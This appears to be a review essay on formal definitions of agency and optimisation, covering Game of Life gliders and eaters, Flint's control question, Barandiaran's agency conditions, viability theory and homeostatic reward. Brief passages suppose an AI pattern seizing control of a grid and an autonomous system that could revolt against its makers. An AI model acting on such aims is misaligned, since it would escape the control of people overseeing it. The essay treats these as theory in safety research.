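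The word "cognitive" has a similar problem. Maturana and Varela applied it to every living system, with or without a nervous system. Beer concedes that the usage is controversial and offers "domain of interactions" as a more neutral term. Gaul keeps the word but doesn't insist on it, provided that people recognise a continuity from cells to humans in how organisms respond to their surroundings. By Gaul's analysis, though, a block also has a cognitive domain, whose only interaction is that the block stays where it is. The neutral term would not change any count in the 2014 and 2024 papers, and it would make readers less likely to imagine that the glider perceives anything.

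## Optimisation defined and tested in the same toy world

Beer asked how a glider in the Game of Life stays in existence, but the alignment researchers who took up the game were more interested in what a pattern can bring about.

### Optimizing systems

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* starts from a definition by Alex Flint, an independent alignment researcher. In the paper's summary, an optimizing system moves to a small set of target states from a broad basin of attraction, despite perturbations. A ball in a valley is a weak example. It ends up at the bottom wherever in the valley it starts, and a push along the way only delays it. A team of builders with a blueprint is a much stronger example, because they rebuild a wall if somebody knocks it down. A satellite isn't an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

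The definition covers the whole system, builders and bricks together, so nobody has to decide which part is the agent. In some cases there may be no such part. A tree, for example, grows to full size from a seed and can regrow from a stump, but one can't divide it into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised.

Flint grades these systems by robustness (how many kinds of perturbation they can absorb, and how large) and retargetability (whether a small change would give them a different target). A robot that carries a vase to a shelf is retargetable because altering a few memory cells could send it to another shelf, whereas no change that small would make a ball settle somewhere else in the valley.

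This definition is very close to that of an attractor, which makes it precise but also lets in some uninteresting cases. *Defining optimization*, a reference page on the concept, calls attractors "boring optimization", since people care about optimisation because it is unusual or impressive. It also points out that one could describe any system as optimising for whatever it ended up doing, much as a suitable utility function makes a glider a perfect maximiser. Flint's condition that the target be smaller than the basin helps with this, provided there is a way to compare their sizes.

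### Controlling a huge grid from one corner

*Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (Flint, 2021) poses what it calls the control question. A designer chooses the starting state of a square in one corner of a grid. The grid has 10<sup>30</sup> cells on each side and the square has 10<sup>20</sup>, so the square covers one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the grid. Every other cell starts on or off at random, and the designer can't see those cells in advance. The question is whether the designer can fill the square so that, after 10<sup>60</sup> steps, the whole grid looks like a giant smiley face.

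Flint asked only for success on 99% of random starts, because a reader had pointed out that the random region might happen to contain only a copy of the designer's pattern, rotated by 180 degrees, in the opposite corner. The grid would then stay symmetrical forever, and a smiley face doesn't have that symmetry. He also asked for a close resemblance to the target rather than an exact match, because there are far more possible grids than ways to fill the corner, and because some patterns have no predecessor and so can never arise.

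To succeed, a pattern would have to work in unknown surroundings, and a single stray cell can break most machines in the Game of Life. Flint thought an AI could plausibly solve this problem. Patterns can act as logic gates, and Rendell (2011), in *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life*, built a machine from such parts that can carry out any computation. An AI built this way would also need sensors and some way of moving or growing. Flint's "AI hypothesis" is that any pattern that gains control of a region much larger than itself does so through perception, cognition and action recognisably like an AI's. To exclude explosions, he required that the pattern be able to produce an arbitrary simple shape.

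One commenter objected that no intelligence of this kind is necessary. A random region soon settles into what hobbyists call ash, which consists of small, scattered patterns that either stay still or oscillate. Ash has the same statistical make-up everywhere, so any method that clears it will work across the entire grid, and the designer can build that method into the starting pattern. Carrying out the method would not take great intelligence, even though finding it might. If ash can't be cleared, making the pattern intelligent won't help.

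The random region is unlikely to contain rival AIs. A given pattern of *n* cells has a 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup> chance of appearing at any position, and the grid has 10<sup>60</sup> positions, so patterns that fit in a 14-by-14 square should appear by chance, but not much larger ones. Dave Greene, an expert on Game of Life constructions, reported in the comments that experiments up to October 2021 had made a workable ash-clearing mechanism look much more likely, though nobody had fully proven one.

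Flint answered that matter in our own universe is also spread fairly evenly, but a small device that rearranged the cosmos would still seem to require something like an AI. He wanted to know why the Game of Life would be different, if it was. This is a fair question, but it doesn't save the hypothesis for the Game of Life, because the control question fixes the rule and the kind of randomness in advance, so the pattern never has to learn anything. As another commenter suggested, a better test would require the pattern to discover the rule or detect regularities in its surroundings.

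The hypothesis also depends on a very broad idea of what resembles an AI. When a reader asked about trees and bacteria, which started small and reshaped the Earth, Flint accepted them as examples of the same phenomenon and saw no fundamental difference in kind between them, humans and future AIs. The reader thought this a highly nonstandard use of "AI". This breadth brings his claim close to the subject of artificial life, and he had considered calling it the "life hypothesis".

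### Robustness and retargetability in symbols

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, who wrote *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, set out to make Flint's two measures exact. They used the following terms:

- A pattern is a state of the whole infinite grid, or formally a function from ℤ × ℤ to {true, false}. It is finite if only finitely many cells are on.
- The agent is a finite pattern *p*, and its surroundings are another pattern *c*, called the context.
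- A mask *m* is a third pattern, which marks the cells that the agent will occupy. By default it covers the agent's on cells and all their neighbours.
- Instantiation puts the agent into the context. The result is the pattern *c*<sub>*m*</sub>(*p*), whose cell at (*i*, *j*) is *p*(*i*, *j*) if *m*(*i*, *j*) is true and *c*(*i*, *j*) otherwise.

For a glider, the default mask covers exactly the 22 cells that Beer counted as the glider. The instantiation operation lets one ask what a pattern would have done elsewhere.

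A target is a set of patterns *P*, called a property. A run achieves *P* if the grid is in one of those patterns at some step, and fixes *P* if the grid is in one of them at every step from some point on. Writing *c*(*p*) for the agent in its context, Krakovna and Kumar define their two measures like this:

- *p* is robust for *P* within a set of contexts *C* if, for every *c* in *C*, the run that starts from *c*(*p*) achieves *P*.
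- *p* is retargetable for a set of goals *G* if there is a set of contexts *C* such that, for every *P*<sub>*i*</sub> in *G*, a small change turns *p* into some *p*<sub>*i*</sub> that is robust for *P*<sub>*i*</sub> within *C*.

The basin of attraction is then the largest set of contexts within which *p* is robust for *P*. All perturbations come from inside the game, so to test what happens when something hits the agent at step 50, one chooses a context containing a glider that will reach it at that step.

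Their main example of robustness is the eater, a seven-cell pattern that never changes when left alone. In the frames below, a glider travelling down and to the right runs into one:

```
step 0             step 1             step 2             step 3
. . # . . . . .    . # . . . . . .    . . # . . . . .    . . . . . . . .
# . # . . . . .    . . # # . . . .    . . . # . . . .    . . # . . . . .
. # # . . . . .    . # # # . . . .    . # . . . . . .    . . . . . . . .
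. . . . # # . .    . . . # # # . .    . . . . . # . .    . . . . # # . .
. . . . # . # .    . . . . # . # .    . . . # # . # .    . . . . # . # .
. . . . . . # .    . . . . . . # .    . . . . . . # .    . . . . . . # .
. . . . . . # #    . . . . . . # #    . . . . . . # #    . . . . . . # #
```

By step 2, the crowding has killed the eater's top-left cell, and a stray cell has appeared beside the one below it. At step 3, the missing cell is back and the stray one has gone. The last remnant of the glider dies at step 4, leaving the eater alone on the board. So if *P* contains only the board with the eater alone on it, the eater is robust for *P* within contexts that send it gliders like this one. Krakovna and Kumar originally wrote that an eater could deal with any spaceship (a moving pattern) heading towards it, but a reader pointed out that it works only for gliders, only along a specific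 diagonal, and possibly only if they arrive in the right phase.

A glider gun illustrates retargetability. The best-known gun, which Bill Gosper discovered, emits a glider every 30 steps. Suppose the board is divided into four quadrants and *P*<sub>*i*</sub> is the property that quadrant *i* contains a glider. Rotating the gun makes it fire into a different quadrant, so it is retargetable for all four goals, as long as the contexts contain only unchanging patterns that stay out of its way. But rotation alters many cells, so it counts as a small change only if one measures a change by the length of its description.

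The other example is a Turing machine that computes a function *f*. For each input *x*, the goal *P*<sub>*x*</sub> is that the output tape should contain *f*(*x*), and writing *x* on the input tape retargets the machine. This is a small change by any of the measures that Krakovna and Kumar considered. But by the same standard a pocket calculator is also highly retargetable, and the permitted contexts again contain nothing that ever touches the machine. Krakovna and Kumar suspect that retargetability and robustness may conflict, because whatever makes a pattern easy to redirect also allows its surroundings to redirect it. For example, a stray glider that altered the input tape would change the machine's target.

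### The verdicts and the problem of size

Krakovna and Kumar matched each of four patterns to one of Flint's examples:

| Pattern | Flint's example | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Bottle cap | No |
| Glider | Satellite in orbit | No |
| Eater | Ball in a valley | Yes |
| Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Ball in a valley with a robot | Yes |

The block stays in place but does nothing beyond existing. The glider can change course after a collision but doesn't return to its old course. A mobile eater, if anyone could build one, would move around searching for other patterns to consume.

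The list originally included the empty board, because a few stray cells added to an empty board soon die and leave it empty again. After readers questioned this, Krakovna and Kumar realised that the same is true of every finite pattern. For example, a lone cell placed far from a block dies after one step and leaves the block alone again. By this criterion every finite pattern is an optimizing system, which they called "not very interesting", and they withdrew the example.

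One reader accepted the result and described a distant lone cell and an eater as two independent optimizing systems, since neither affects the other before the lone cell dies. The pair of distant gliders needed the same fix when the question was what counts as one individual. Separating the cell from the eater doesn't explain why anyone should care about one and not the other.

The eater's advantage over the block must therefore be one of degree, and the post doesn't settle how to measure it. Counting members doesn't work, because each target contains just one pattern and the two sets of contexts are infinite and equal in size, since the eater's can include any finite number of suitable gliders and the block's any finite number of distant lone cells. Krakovna and Kumar also considered the number of on cells, the area a pattern covers, and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest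 program that produces something), but they weren't satisfied that any of these was right. Until someone settles on a measure, the table's entries for the four patterns are sensible intuitions that don't yet follow from the definitions.

The intuition about the block is also open to some doubt. A block can replace a missing cell, but the definition doesn't count this, because the mask guarantees that the agent starts out whole and no other pattern in the game simply deletes a cell. Rendell also lists the block, alongside the eater, as a way to remove the debris left by one of the gun's components.

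### Two verdicts on the same patterns

A commenter on the post asks whether anybody has investigated how patterns fare across a range of contexts. Beer tested the glider in this way in 2014, but the replies point to hobbyist forums, and neither the post nor its comments mention him.

A pattern has to reach its target only once to count as robust, but it has to keep its organisation at every step to remain the same individual in Beer's sense. By the standard that Beer and colleagues apply to gliders, the eater in the frames above doesn't survive eating, and the eater at step 3 is a new one. Yet the eater is the post's best example of an optimizing system. A glider turned around by its surroundings is still the same glider by Beer's analysis, but Krakovna and Kumar reject it as an optimizing system because it doesn't recover its course.

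Both verdicts are correct, because a house can go up on schedule even if every builder is replaced along the way, and a builder can live to ninety without finishing a house. Flint's kind of definition is more useful for predicting what will happen to the world. However, it doesn't identify who or what is responsible, and anyone who wants to correct or switch off an agent has to be able to find it.

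### Keeping track of an agent that moves

One reader asked whether the mask follows a glider as it moves. Krakovna and Kumar replied that the mask applies only at the start of the run. They said that finding the agent again later might require some kind of "un-instantiation", which they hadn't worked out.

In *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, Martin Biehl, whose 2017 doctoral thesis was about formal definitions of agents, explains why this is harder than it sounds. He considers the obvious approach, which is to split the Game of Life into two interacting machines, an agent and an environment. The agent has internal states *V*, receives percepts and returns actions. The environment has states *E*, receives the actions and returns the percepts. When connected, the two machines should behave exactly like the original grid.

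One trouble with this is that gliders form and fall apart, so the split would have to appear and disappear with them. But it fails even while the glider exists. A fixed split needs a function *f* from *X*, the set of all grid states, to *V*, which says what state the glider is in for any given state of the grid. Now consider this board:

```
. # . . . . .
. . # . . . .
# # # . . . .
. . . . . . .
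. . . . . . .
. . . . # . #
. . . . . # #
. . . . . # .
```

If nothing disturbs the glider at the top left, in seventeen steps it will have exactly the position and shape that the lower glider has now. Suppose *f* is meant to track a glider that starts at the top left. If the run has just begun, *f* should return the upper glider's state. If the run began seventeen steps ago, the tracked glider is now the lower one, and *f* should return that glider's state instead. The grid is the same in both cases, so no function of the grid alone can give both answers.

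An observer who had watched the whole run would have no difficulty, because the gliders' histories differ. The argument therefore shows only that no fixed rule can find the glider's boundary from a snapshot, not that the boundary doesn't exist. It doesn't affect Krakovna and Kumar's definitions as they stand, since those need a split only at step 0, but their un-instantiation would have to use the pattern's history. The same limit applies to any attempt to use a fixed map from the grid's state to interpret a glider as having beliefs or goals.

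Biehl connects this to AI safety. Proving that an AI system will interact safely with living things requires a faithful formal model of both, and both come into existence, move around, maintain themselves for a while and then break or die. He regards gliders and similar patterns as the closest known analogue inside a fully specified system, though no known pattern has all of these features. He sees promise in mathematical tools that let the connections between systems change over time. These might handle an agent that moves, but he expects that modelling agents that appear, grow or replicate will need further work.

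## Agency defined by individuality, asymmetry and norms

A method that could follow a glider through a whole run still wouldn't show that the glider does anything. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out what else an individual needs to count as an agent. They complained that most researchers who simulated agents or built robots took the concept for granted. Existing definitions mostly relied on equally unclear words like "perceive" and "act", but they shared the idea of a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. Barandiaran and colleagues turned this idea into three conditions.

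### The three conditions

Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. This excludes a gas in a container, because the container sets the gas's limits. It also excludes a desk with its lamp, pens and computer, which form a single "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. An observer can draw a boundary around almost anything, but the observer is an agent too. If every agent needed another agent to draw its boundary, the explanation would never end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that agents must be individuals without an observer's help. Their candidates for such individuals are closed, precarious networks, an idea that grew out of the theory of autopoiesis.

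Interactional asymmetry means the system is the source of its interaction with the environment. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth is good for it, but the mother is the one acting.

Asymmetry was the hardest condition to make exact. A gliding bird steers with slight movements of its wings while the wind carries it, which is a problem for defining an agent as the source of the energy for its actions. A statistical measure of how strongly agent and environment influence each other has trouble distinguishing somebody who dives off a cliff from somebody who falls off it, because the two differ for only a split second before gravity dominates in both cases.

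Barandiaran and colleagues settled for something weaker, which they call modulation. Like Beer, they describe the system and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems, but they add a third equation:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*

Here *S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that determine how each affects the other. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. In the third, the system's state changes some of those conditions, *p*, during an interval *T*. For the diver, *p* includes her contact with the ground. Her leg muscles end that contact, and she then falls under gravity. A gust of wind could also push her off, but the environment typically changes such conditions only by accident, while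 an agent changes them systematically and repeatedly.

Normativity is the condition that some outcomes count as better or worse for the system itself. Barandiaran and colleagues introduce it with the tremor of Parkinson's disease. The patient is an individual and her own body drives the movement, but trembling isn't something she does, because it doesn't answer to any norm of hers. A norm has to be something the system can fail to meet. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity, so the law isn't a norm for the planet, and an astronomer who would prefer a different orbit doesn't give it one. (The tremor is a less clean example than it looks. Barandiaran and colleagues also hold that an isolated mechanism inside the system can't be what drives an agent, and by that standard the tremor fails asymmetry as well.)

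### Adaptivity and the full definition

Individuality already provides a simple norm. A network that has to keep producing itself can stop doing so, and whatever would stop it is bad for it. But this norm has only two grades, alive and dead. In 2005, Di Paolo argued that self-production alone can't explain how things can go badly for an organism that is still alive, such as one that is ill.

His remedy was adaptivity. An adaptive system responds differently when heading towards a limit of its survival than when heading away from it, and its response tends to turn it back before it reaches the limit. This gives an action a beginning and an end, because the system activates some mechanism when it senses that things are getting worse and switches it off once the mechanism has reversed the trend.

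The full definition of 2009 combines these ideas. A system *S* is an agent for a particular coupling with its environment if and only if:

1. *S* is a closed, precarious network of processes, and it depends on conditions that in turn depend on its environment.
2. *S* alters the constraints on that coupling, and the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up *S*.

Because the definition applies to one coupling at a time, the patient can be an agent when she walks across the room but not when her hand shakes. The definition doesn't mention life or chemistry. Barandiaran and colleagues think life is sufficient for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its interactions, but they don't think it is necessary.

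### Six hard cases

Barandiaran and colleagues discuss the tremor, the bacterium and robots. The other verdicts below follow from applying their conditions.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norms of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Arguably | No | No |
| Hand-programmed robot | No | Arguably | No | No |
| Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Glider | Yes, by Beer's analysis | No | Survival only | No |
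| Storm | Apparently | Depends on the model | Survival only | No, given adaptivity |
| Bacterium climbing a sugar gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its metabolism guides it | Yes |

A thermostat affects a room's temperature by switching on a heater when the room gets cold. But its parts would last just as well if they were separated, and whether the room is at 15 degrees or 25 matters only to the person who set the dial, not to the thermostat.

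A hand-programmed robot is more elaborate, but its engineers still decided what belongs to it and what it should do. A robot that finds its own charger seems closer to an agent because its energy can run out, but an empty battery only stops it until somebody recharges it, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside isn't a model of agency, which would exclude most programs that learn from reward and most evolved agents. They allow, however, that a model can explore one aspect of agency without satisfying every condition.

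A hurricane is a harder case. Warm, moist air rises and condenses, the heat this releases drives the winds, and the winds evaporate more water from the sea. Each process would die down without the others, so the hurricane seems to be an individual, and warm water is good for it in the minimal sense. If the definition is read literally, the hurricane might even meet the remaining conditions, because its winds change the surface of the sea in a way that increases evaporation, which helps keep the storm going.

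A hurricane more clearly lacks adaptivity. When it moves over cold water, its winds drop, which reduces evaporation and weakens the storm further. An adaptive system would act to offset the loss. The second part of the definition is therefore too weak as worded, unless the helpful change has to be a response to a threat. Barandiaran and colleagues add this requirement in their commentary, where they say an agent must compensate for deviations from its norm.

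The glider fails the same condition because it can't compensate for anything. A bacterium can compensate, but only by using some proxy for the limits of its survival, and whether it meets the condition depends a good deal on what that proxy is.

### A cell whose metabolism controls its movement

Chemotaxis is movement in response to a chemical. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims roughly straight, tumbles to a random new heading and swims again. It tumbles less often while conditions are improving, so on average it climbs a sugar gradient without aiming at anything. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium only needs access to one quantity that rises and falls over time, not to the layout of its surroundings.

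In the standard account of bacterial chemotaxis, receptors on the cell's surface detect particular chemicals and control the tumbling whether or not the cell can use those chemicals. This makes the cell uncomfortably similar to a thermostat, except that natural selection has set its target instead of an engineer. The cell could keep moving towards a useless chemical that happened to fit its receptors. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify useful behaviour produced by a mechanism that works independently of the rest of the organism, such as a reflex. The bacterium in their list of examples is specifically one whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism.

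Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, simulated a very simple cell of this type. Its metabolism is a self-sustaining reaction that turns resources from the surroundings into more of its own catalyst. The catalyst decays, so the cell has to keep finding resources. The state of its metabolism affects how often the cell tumbles, and the cell has no receptor for any particular chemical.

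Metabolism-based control was enough for the simulated cells to gather where resources were plentiful and to avoid a chemical that interfered with the metabolic reaction, with no separate rule for either. A fixed rule connecting a sugar sensor to movement could make a cell climb a sugar gradient in the same way. But if something blocks the reaction that uses sugar, the cell with the fixed rule keeps climbing, while the metabolism-based cell is no longer attracted to sugar. The same mechanism also lets the metabolism-based cell respond to any new chemical that helps or harms its metabolism.

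The model shows that chemotaxis of this kind needs very little machinery, but the norm is not entirely the cell's own, because the modellers chose how metabolism affects tumbling. If they had reversed the effect, the cell would have moved away from food while still needing it to survive. The current state of the metabolism is also only a proxy for survival. The cell would be attracted to a chemical that sped up the reaction now and destroyed the cell an hour later.

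### Habits that maintain themselves

Metabolism explains little about why someone stays up late to finish a crossword. Barandiaran and colleagues suggested in 2009 that behaviour might have its own self-maintaining organisation, made of habits, with norms that don't reduce to biological survival.

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling Habits as Self-Sustaining Patterns of Sensorimotor Behavior*, modelled habits in a simulated robot. The robot's sensor readings and motor settings at any moment form a point in a space, and its behaviour traces a path through that space. The controller records the path's direction at the points it visits. When the robot's state comes near one of those points again, the record pushes the motor settings to change in the recorded direction. Records strengthen when the robot's state passes near them and fade when it doesn't.

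Under some conditions, the robot settled into patterns of behavior that sustained themselves. Such a habit is precarious, as the definition requires, because it lasts only while the robot keeps performing it, and the robot performs it because it has lasted. It also depends on the robot's body and surroundings, since different surroundings would produce different sensor readings and the robot's path would no longer match its old records. Some of these patterns can adapt to a changed environment in ways that help them persist.

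If habits are individuals in this sense, a body and its habits can have conflicting norms. A smoker's habit, for example, maintains itself while damaging the smoker's lungs. This seems an improvement over a theory in which everything an organism does must serve its survival.

A habit needs more than self-sustaining repetition to count as an agent, because self-maintaining patterns are common and the definition would risk including too many of them. For example, people cross a lawn where the grass is already worn, and their crossing keeps it worn. The path does nothing when walkers begin to drift away, so it fails the adaptivity requirement, as the storm does.

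### Language models and tool-using agents

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the conditions to large language models and concluded that the models fail the individuality and normativity conditions and only partly meet the asymmetry condition.

On individuality, they argue that nothing a model does keeps it in existence, because people maintain it. It also isn't clear whether the individual would be the operations that training has fixed, the text passing through them, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing.

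On normativity, they argue that developers choose the error function that shapes the model, and that nothing is at stake for the model when it answers. As evidence, they point out that a model can often find mistakes in its own output when asked, but doesn't otherwise notice them. This evidence is the weakest part of their case because, as they explain elsewhere, developers have since built self-checking into models trained to reason. But a model that checks its work unprompted still hasn't chosen the standard it checks against, so the argument about where the norm comes from holds.

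They reach a more qualified conclusion about asymmetry. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and then its computation runs its course like a ball rolling downhill. But each word it generates becomes part of its next input, so it partly shapes its own later computation.

Barandiaran and Almendros list five additions that developers use to turn models into agents: longer memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and interaction with other agents. Writing about systems up to mid-2025, they warned that errors could accumulate without a human present to correct them, and cited benchmarks on which agents scored far below people. Agents have improved a great deal since then, which weakens that point, but Barandiaran and Almendros did not base their conclusion on performance.

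The tool-using agents of 2026 are a harder case for the asymmetry condition. An agent that opens a web page, writes notes for its own later use and starts other agents on parts of a task is changing the conditions of its own interaction, which is what the third equation describes. These actions start with a user's instruction, but much human work also starts with an instruction from a manager. If a gliding bird meets the condition, such an agent seems to meet it too.

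Individuality and normativity are much less affected. The model and its notes stay unchanged on a disk whether or not the agent succeeds, and the goal still comes from the user and the developers. An agent that had to earn money to pay for its own computing would come much closer to meeting the definition than one that simply did the same work better. Its earning and its running would depend on each other, and failure would end both. This dependence could count because the definition doesn't require a metabolism.

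Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of genuine autonomy may be a safety feature, because a system that can create its own norms can also revolt. This is a reason not to build such a system. But a system that doesn't meet their definition of agency can still be dangerous, since a system pursuing a goal someone else gave it can do as much damage as one pursuing its own.

### The argument that agency depends on a frame

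McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, raises the question of whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something that people ascribe to them. Barandiaran and colleagues clearly intended the former. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from the 2009 definition and argue that no system is an agent except relative to a reference frame. By this they mean a set of prior commitments whose choice is arbitrary. They treat adaptivity as a separate condition, so the argument has four premises:

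1. Individuality depends on where one draws the boundary, and nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. A stick could count as part of the person holding it or as part of the environment. The boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and quantities such as its best policy can change accordingly.
2. The source of action depends on the choice of variables. In some cases, a causal model with one plausible set of variables contains an agent, and a model of the same system with another set doesn't.
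3. Normativity depends on a principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones, because one can describe any system as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A reward of zero for everything is also consistent with any behaviour at all.
4. Adaptivity depends on which changes count. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

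They conclude that agency depends on a frame because agency consists of these conditions together. Their argument is philosophical, and they acknowledge that they have neither formally defined a frame nor proved the claim.

The 2009 paper contains most of an enactivist reply. On its account, the network of interdependent processes determines the boundary of the individual. A stick isn't part of the person holding it, because it doesn't break down when the person lets go. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium's network would stop without it, not because somebody finds that description useful. The broken thermostat has nothing comparable at stake. Changes count as adaptive when they help to maintain the system. The regress also applies, since somebody has to choose the frame, and that person is an agent. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still defends a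 view of this kind, on which self-maintaining systems far from equilibrium ground a distinct form of causation.

Abel and colleagues could answer that choosing self-maintenance as the standard is itself a commitment, but so is choosing any definition. Whether a whale is a fish depends on what "fish" means, yet nobody concludes that whales are fish only relative to a frame. Velocity is frame-dependent in a stronger sense, because different observers get different values under the same definition. The premises about normativity and adaptivity mostly vary the definition, so they don't establish this stronger frame-dependence.

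The premise about the source of action is a stronger objection, because there the definition stays the same and only the description of the system changes. Abel and colleagues claim only that such cases exist, which is too little to show that every attribution of agency depends on a frame. But Barandiaran and colleagues had already conceded much the same problem, that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a condition that the system modulates or as just another variable coupled to it. For example, the hurricane modulates its coupling with the sea if the modeller includes the sea's roughness among the conditions in *Q*, but the two merely affect each other if the roughness is part of the environment's state *E*.

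One could also accept this dependence and build it into the definition. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, object that the 2009 conditions still rely on notions like action and norms. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment in preparation for further interaction. Sorting incoming information into categories is enough to count as modelling. They call their account perspectival. An atom would qualify only if one regards it as composed of particles rather than as a single thing. This definition avoids the dispute about norms, but it admits many things that hardly anyone would call agents.

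Barandiaran and colleagues set a much stricter standard for a finished definition. Someone should be able to apply it almost automatically to a simulation with unlabeled variables to find the system, its environment and its norms, and to determine whether the system is an agent. They acknowledged that their own definition was still incomplete.

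## Viability and homeostasis as alternatives to maximising utility

Under the 2009 definition of agency, an agent's norms come from whatever keeps the agent going, and such norms usually have an upper limit as well as a lower one. A person needs warmth and salt, for example, but too much or too little of either can kill. An expected utility maximiser can have any preferences, but in discussions of AI risk it usually tries to increase some quantity without limit. Some researchers think artificial agents would be safer if their designers gave them quantities to keep within limits instead.

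### Ashby's homeostat

Ross Ashby developed this idea in the 1940s as part of a theory of how brains adapt. He counted behaviour as adaptive if it keeps all of an organism's essential variables, such as body temperature and blood sugar, within their limits. In 1948 he built a machine, the homeostat, that found such behaviour by trial and error.

The homeostat had four identical units, each with a needle that could swing to either side. Each needle's position set the current its unit sent to the others, and those currents moved the other needles. The essential variables were the four needle positions, and the limits were a band around the centre of each dial. With some connections between the units, a push on one needle soon died away, while with others the movements grew until the needles reached the ends of their dials.

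When a needle left its band, a switch in that unit stepped to another of its 25 settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The new setting changed how the unit responded to the others. The switches kept stepping until they reached a combination, out of 390,625 possible combinations, that held the needles steady. If Ashby then reversed a connection, the needles swung out again and the search restarted. He called this ability to find a new stable arrangement ultrastability.

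A homeostat can go outside its limits while it searches for a better setting, but an animal that did the same would often die, so it has to act before its essential variables leave their limits.

### The viability kernel

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin made this point exact in *Viability Theory* (1991). Let *K* be the viability set, which contains every state that satisfies the limits. The state *x* changes according to a rule d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*), where *u* is the action the system takes. The viability kernel is the part of *K* from which the system can stay in *K* forever:

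Viab(*K*) = {*x*<sub>0</sub> in *K* : some sequence of actions keeps *x*(*t*) in *K* for all *t* ≥ 0}.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with a charger at one end. Its battery holds 10 units, every step costs one unit whether or not the robot moves, and reaching the charger refills the battery. *K* contains every state in which the charge isn't below zero. A robot six squares from the charger with four units left is in *K*, and nothing is wrong with it yet, but it can't get back in time. The kernel contains only the states in which the charge is at least as large as the distance to the charger. (The robot can stay in the kernel by keeping track of those two numbers and nothing else, and there are ways to measure how much of an agent's information supports its survival like this.)

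Beer and colleagues mention a related distinction between viable states from which an agent persists and those from which it will die within a limited time. The limits they derived for the glider guarantee less than a viability kernel does, because a glider in the interior of its viability region is only certain to survive the next step.

The kernel doesn't rank the states inside it. If the robot is three squares from the charger with eight units of charge left, it can do anything that keeps its charge at least equal to its distance. Viability is an alternative to maximising because it rules out some actions and leaves the rest open. But it requires certainty. If the charger has a small chance of failing each day, no state is safe forever and the kernel is empty. The designer must then accept a high probability of staying in *K*, and an agent that tries to maximise that probability is a maximiser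 again.

### Limits from the modeller and limits from the system

Beer and colleagues call a viability limit intrinsic if it follows from the system's own organisation, as the glider's does, and extrinsic if somebody imposes it from outside. Ashby's bands were extrinsic, since leaving its band did not destroy a needle.

*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that monitor their own condition, also uses extrinsic limits. Its variables include available energy, heat and strain on the motors, and each has a preferred range from *v*<sub>min</sub> to *v*<sub>max</sub>. They change from step to step according to

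*v*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *f*(*v*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) + ε<sub>*t*</sub>,

where *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the agent's action, *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state of its surroundings and ε<sub>*t*</sub> is random variation. The ranges don't appear in this equation. As Beer and colleagues point out, the dynamics of an extrinsic model can therefore carry the state over a limit, back from it or along it, whereas a state is on the glider's boundary precisely because the next step destroys the glider.

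They regard the two approaches as complementary, since extrinsic limits are the only practical option for anything too complicated to model as a self-maintaining individual. Extrinsic limits also have a safety advantage, because a designer can set them on things people care about, such as the temperature of a greenhouse, without including the machine's survival.

### Reward as a return to a set point

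In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin combined homeostasis with reinforcement learning. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent has internal variables with a set point, the ideal value of each. Its drive *D* measures how far the variables are from the set point. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), which applies the method to simulated agents, gives the reward as

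*r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = β(*D*<sub>*t*</sub> − *D*<sub>*t*+1</sub>),

where β is a scaling constant. An action earns reward to the extent that it brings the agent closer to the set point.

For example, let there be two variables, nutrition and hydration, with a set point of (10, 10). Let *D* be the ordinary straight-line distance and let β be 1. A meal adds 3 to the first variable. The table follows an agent that starts at (4, 8) and eats four meals in a row:

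| Before the meal | After the meal | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 8) | (7, 8) | 6.325 | 3.606 | +2.72 |
| (7, 8) | (10, 8) | 3.606 | 2.000 | +1.61 |
| (10, 8) | (13, 8) | 2.000 | 3.606 | −1.61 |
| (13, 8) | (16, 8) | 3.606 | 6.325 | −2.72 |

The four meals are identical, but the third is as bad for the agent as the second was good, and the four rewards add up to zero. An agent whose reward equalled the nutrition it gained would get 3 for each meal, 12 in total, and would have as much reason to eat a fifth meal as the first.

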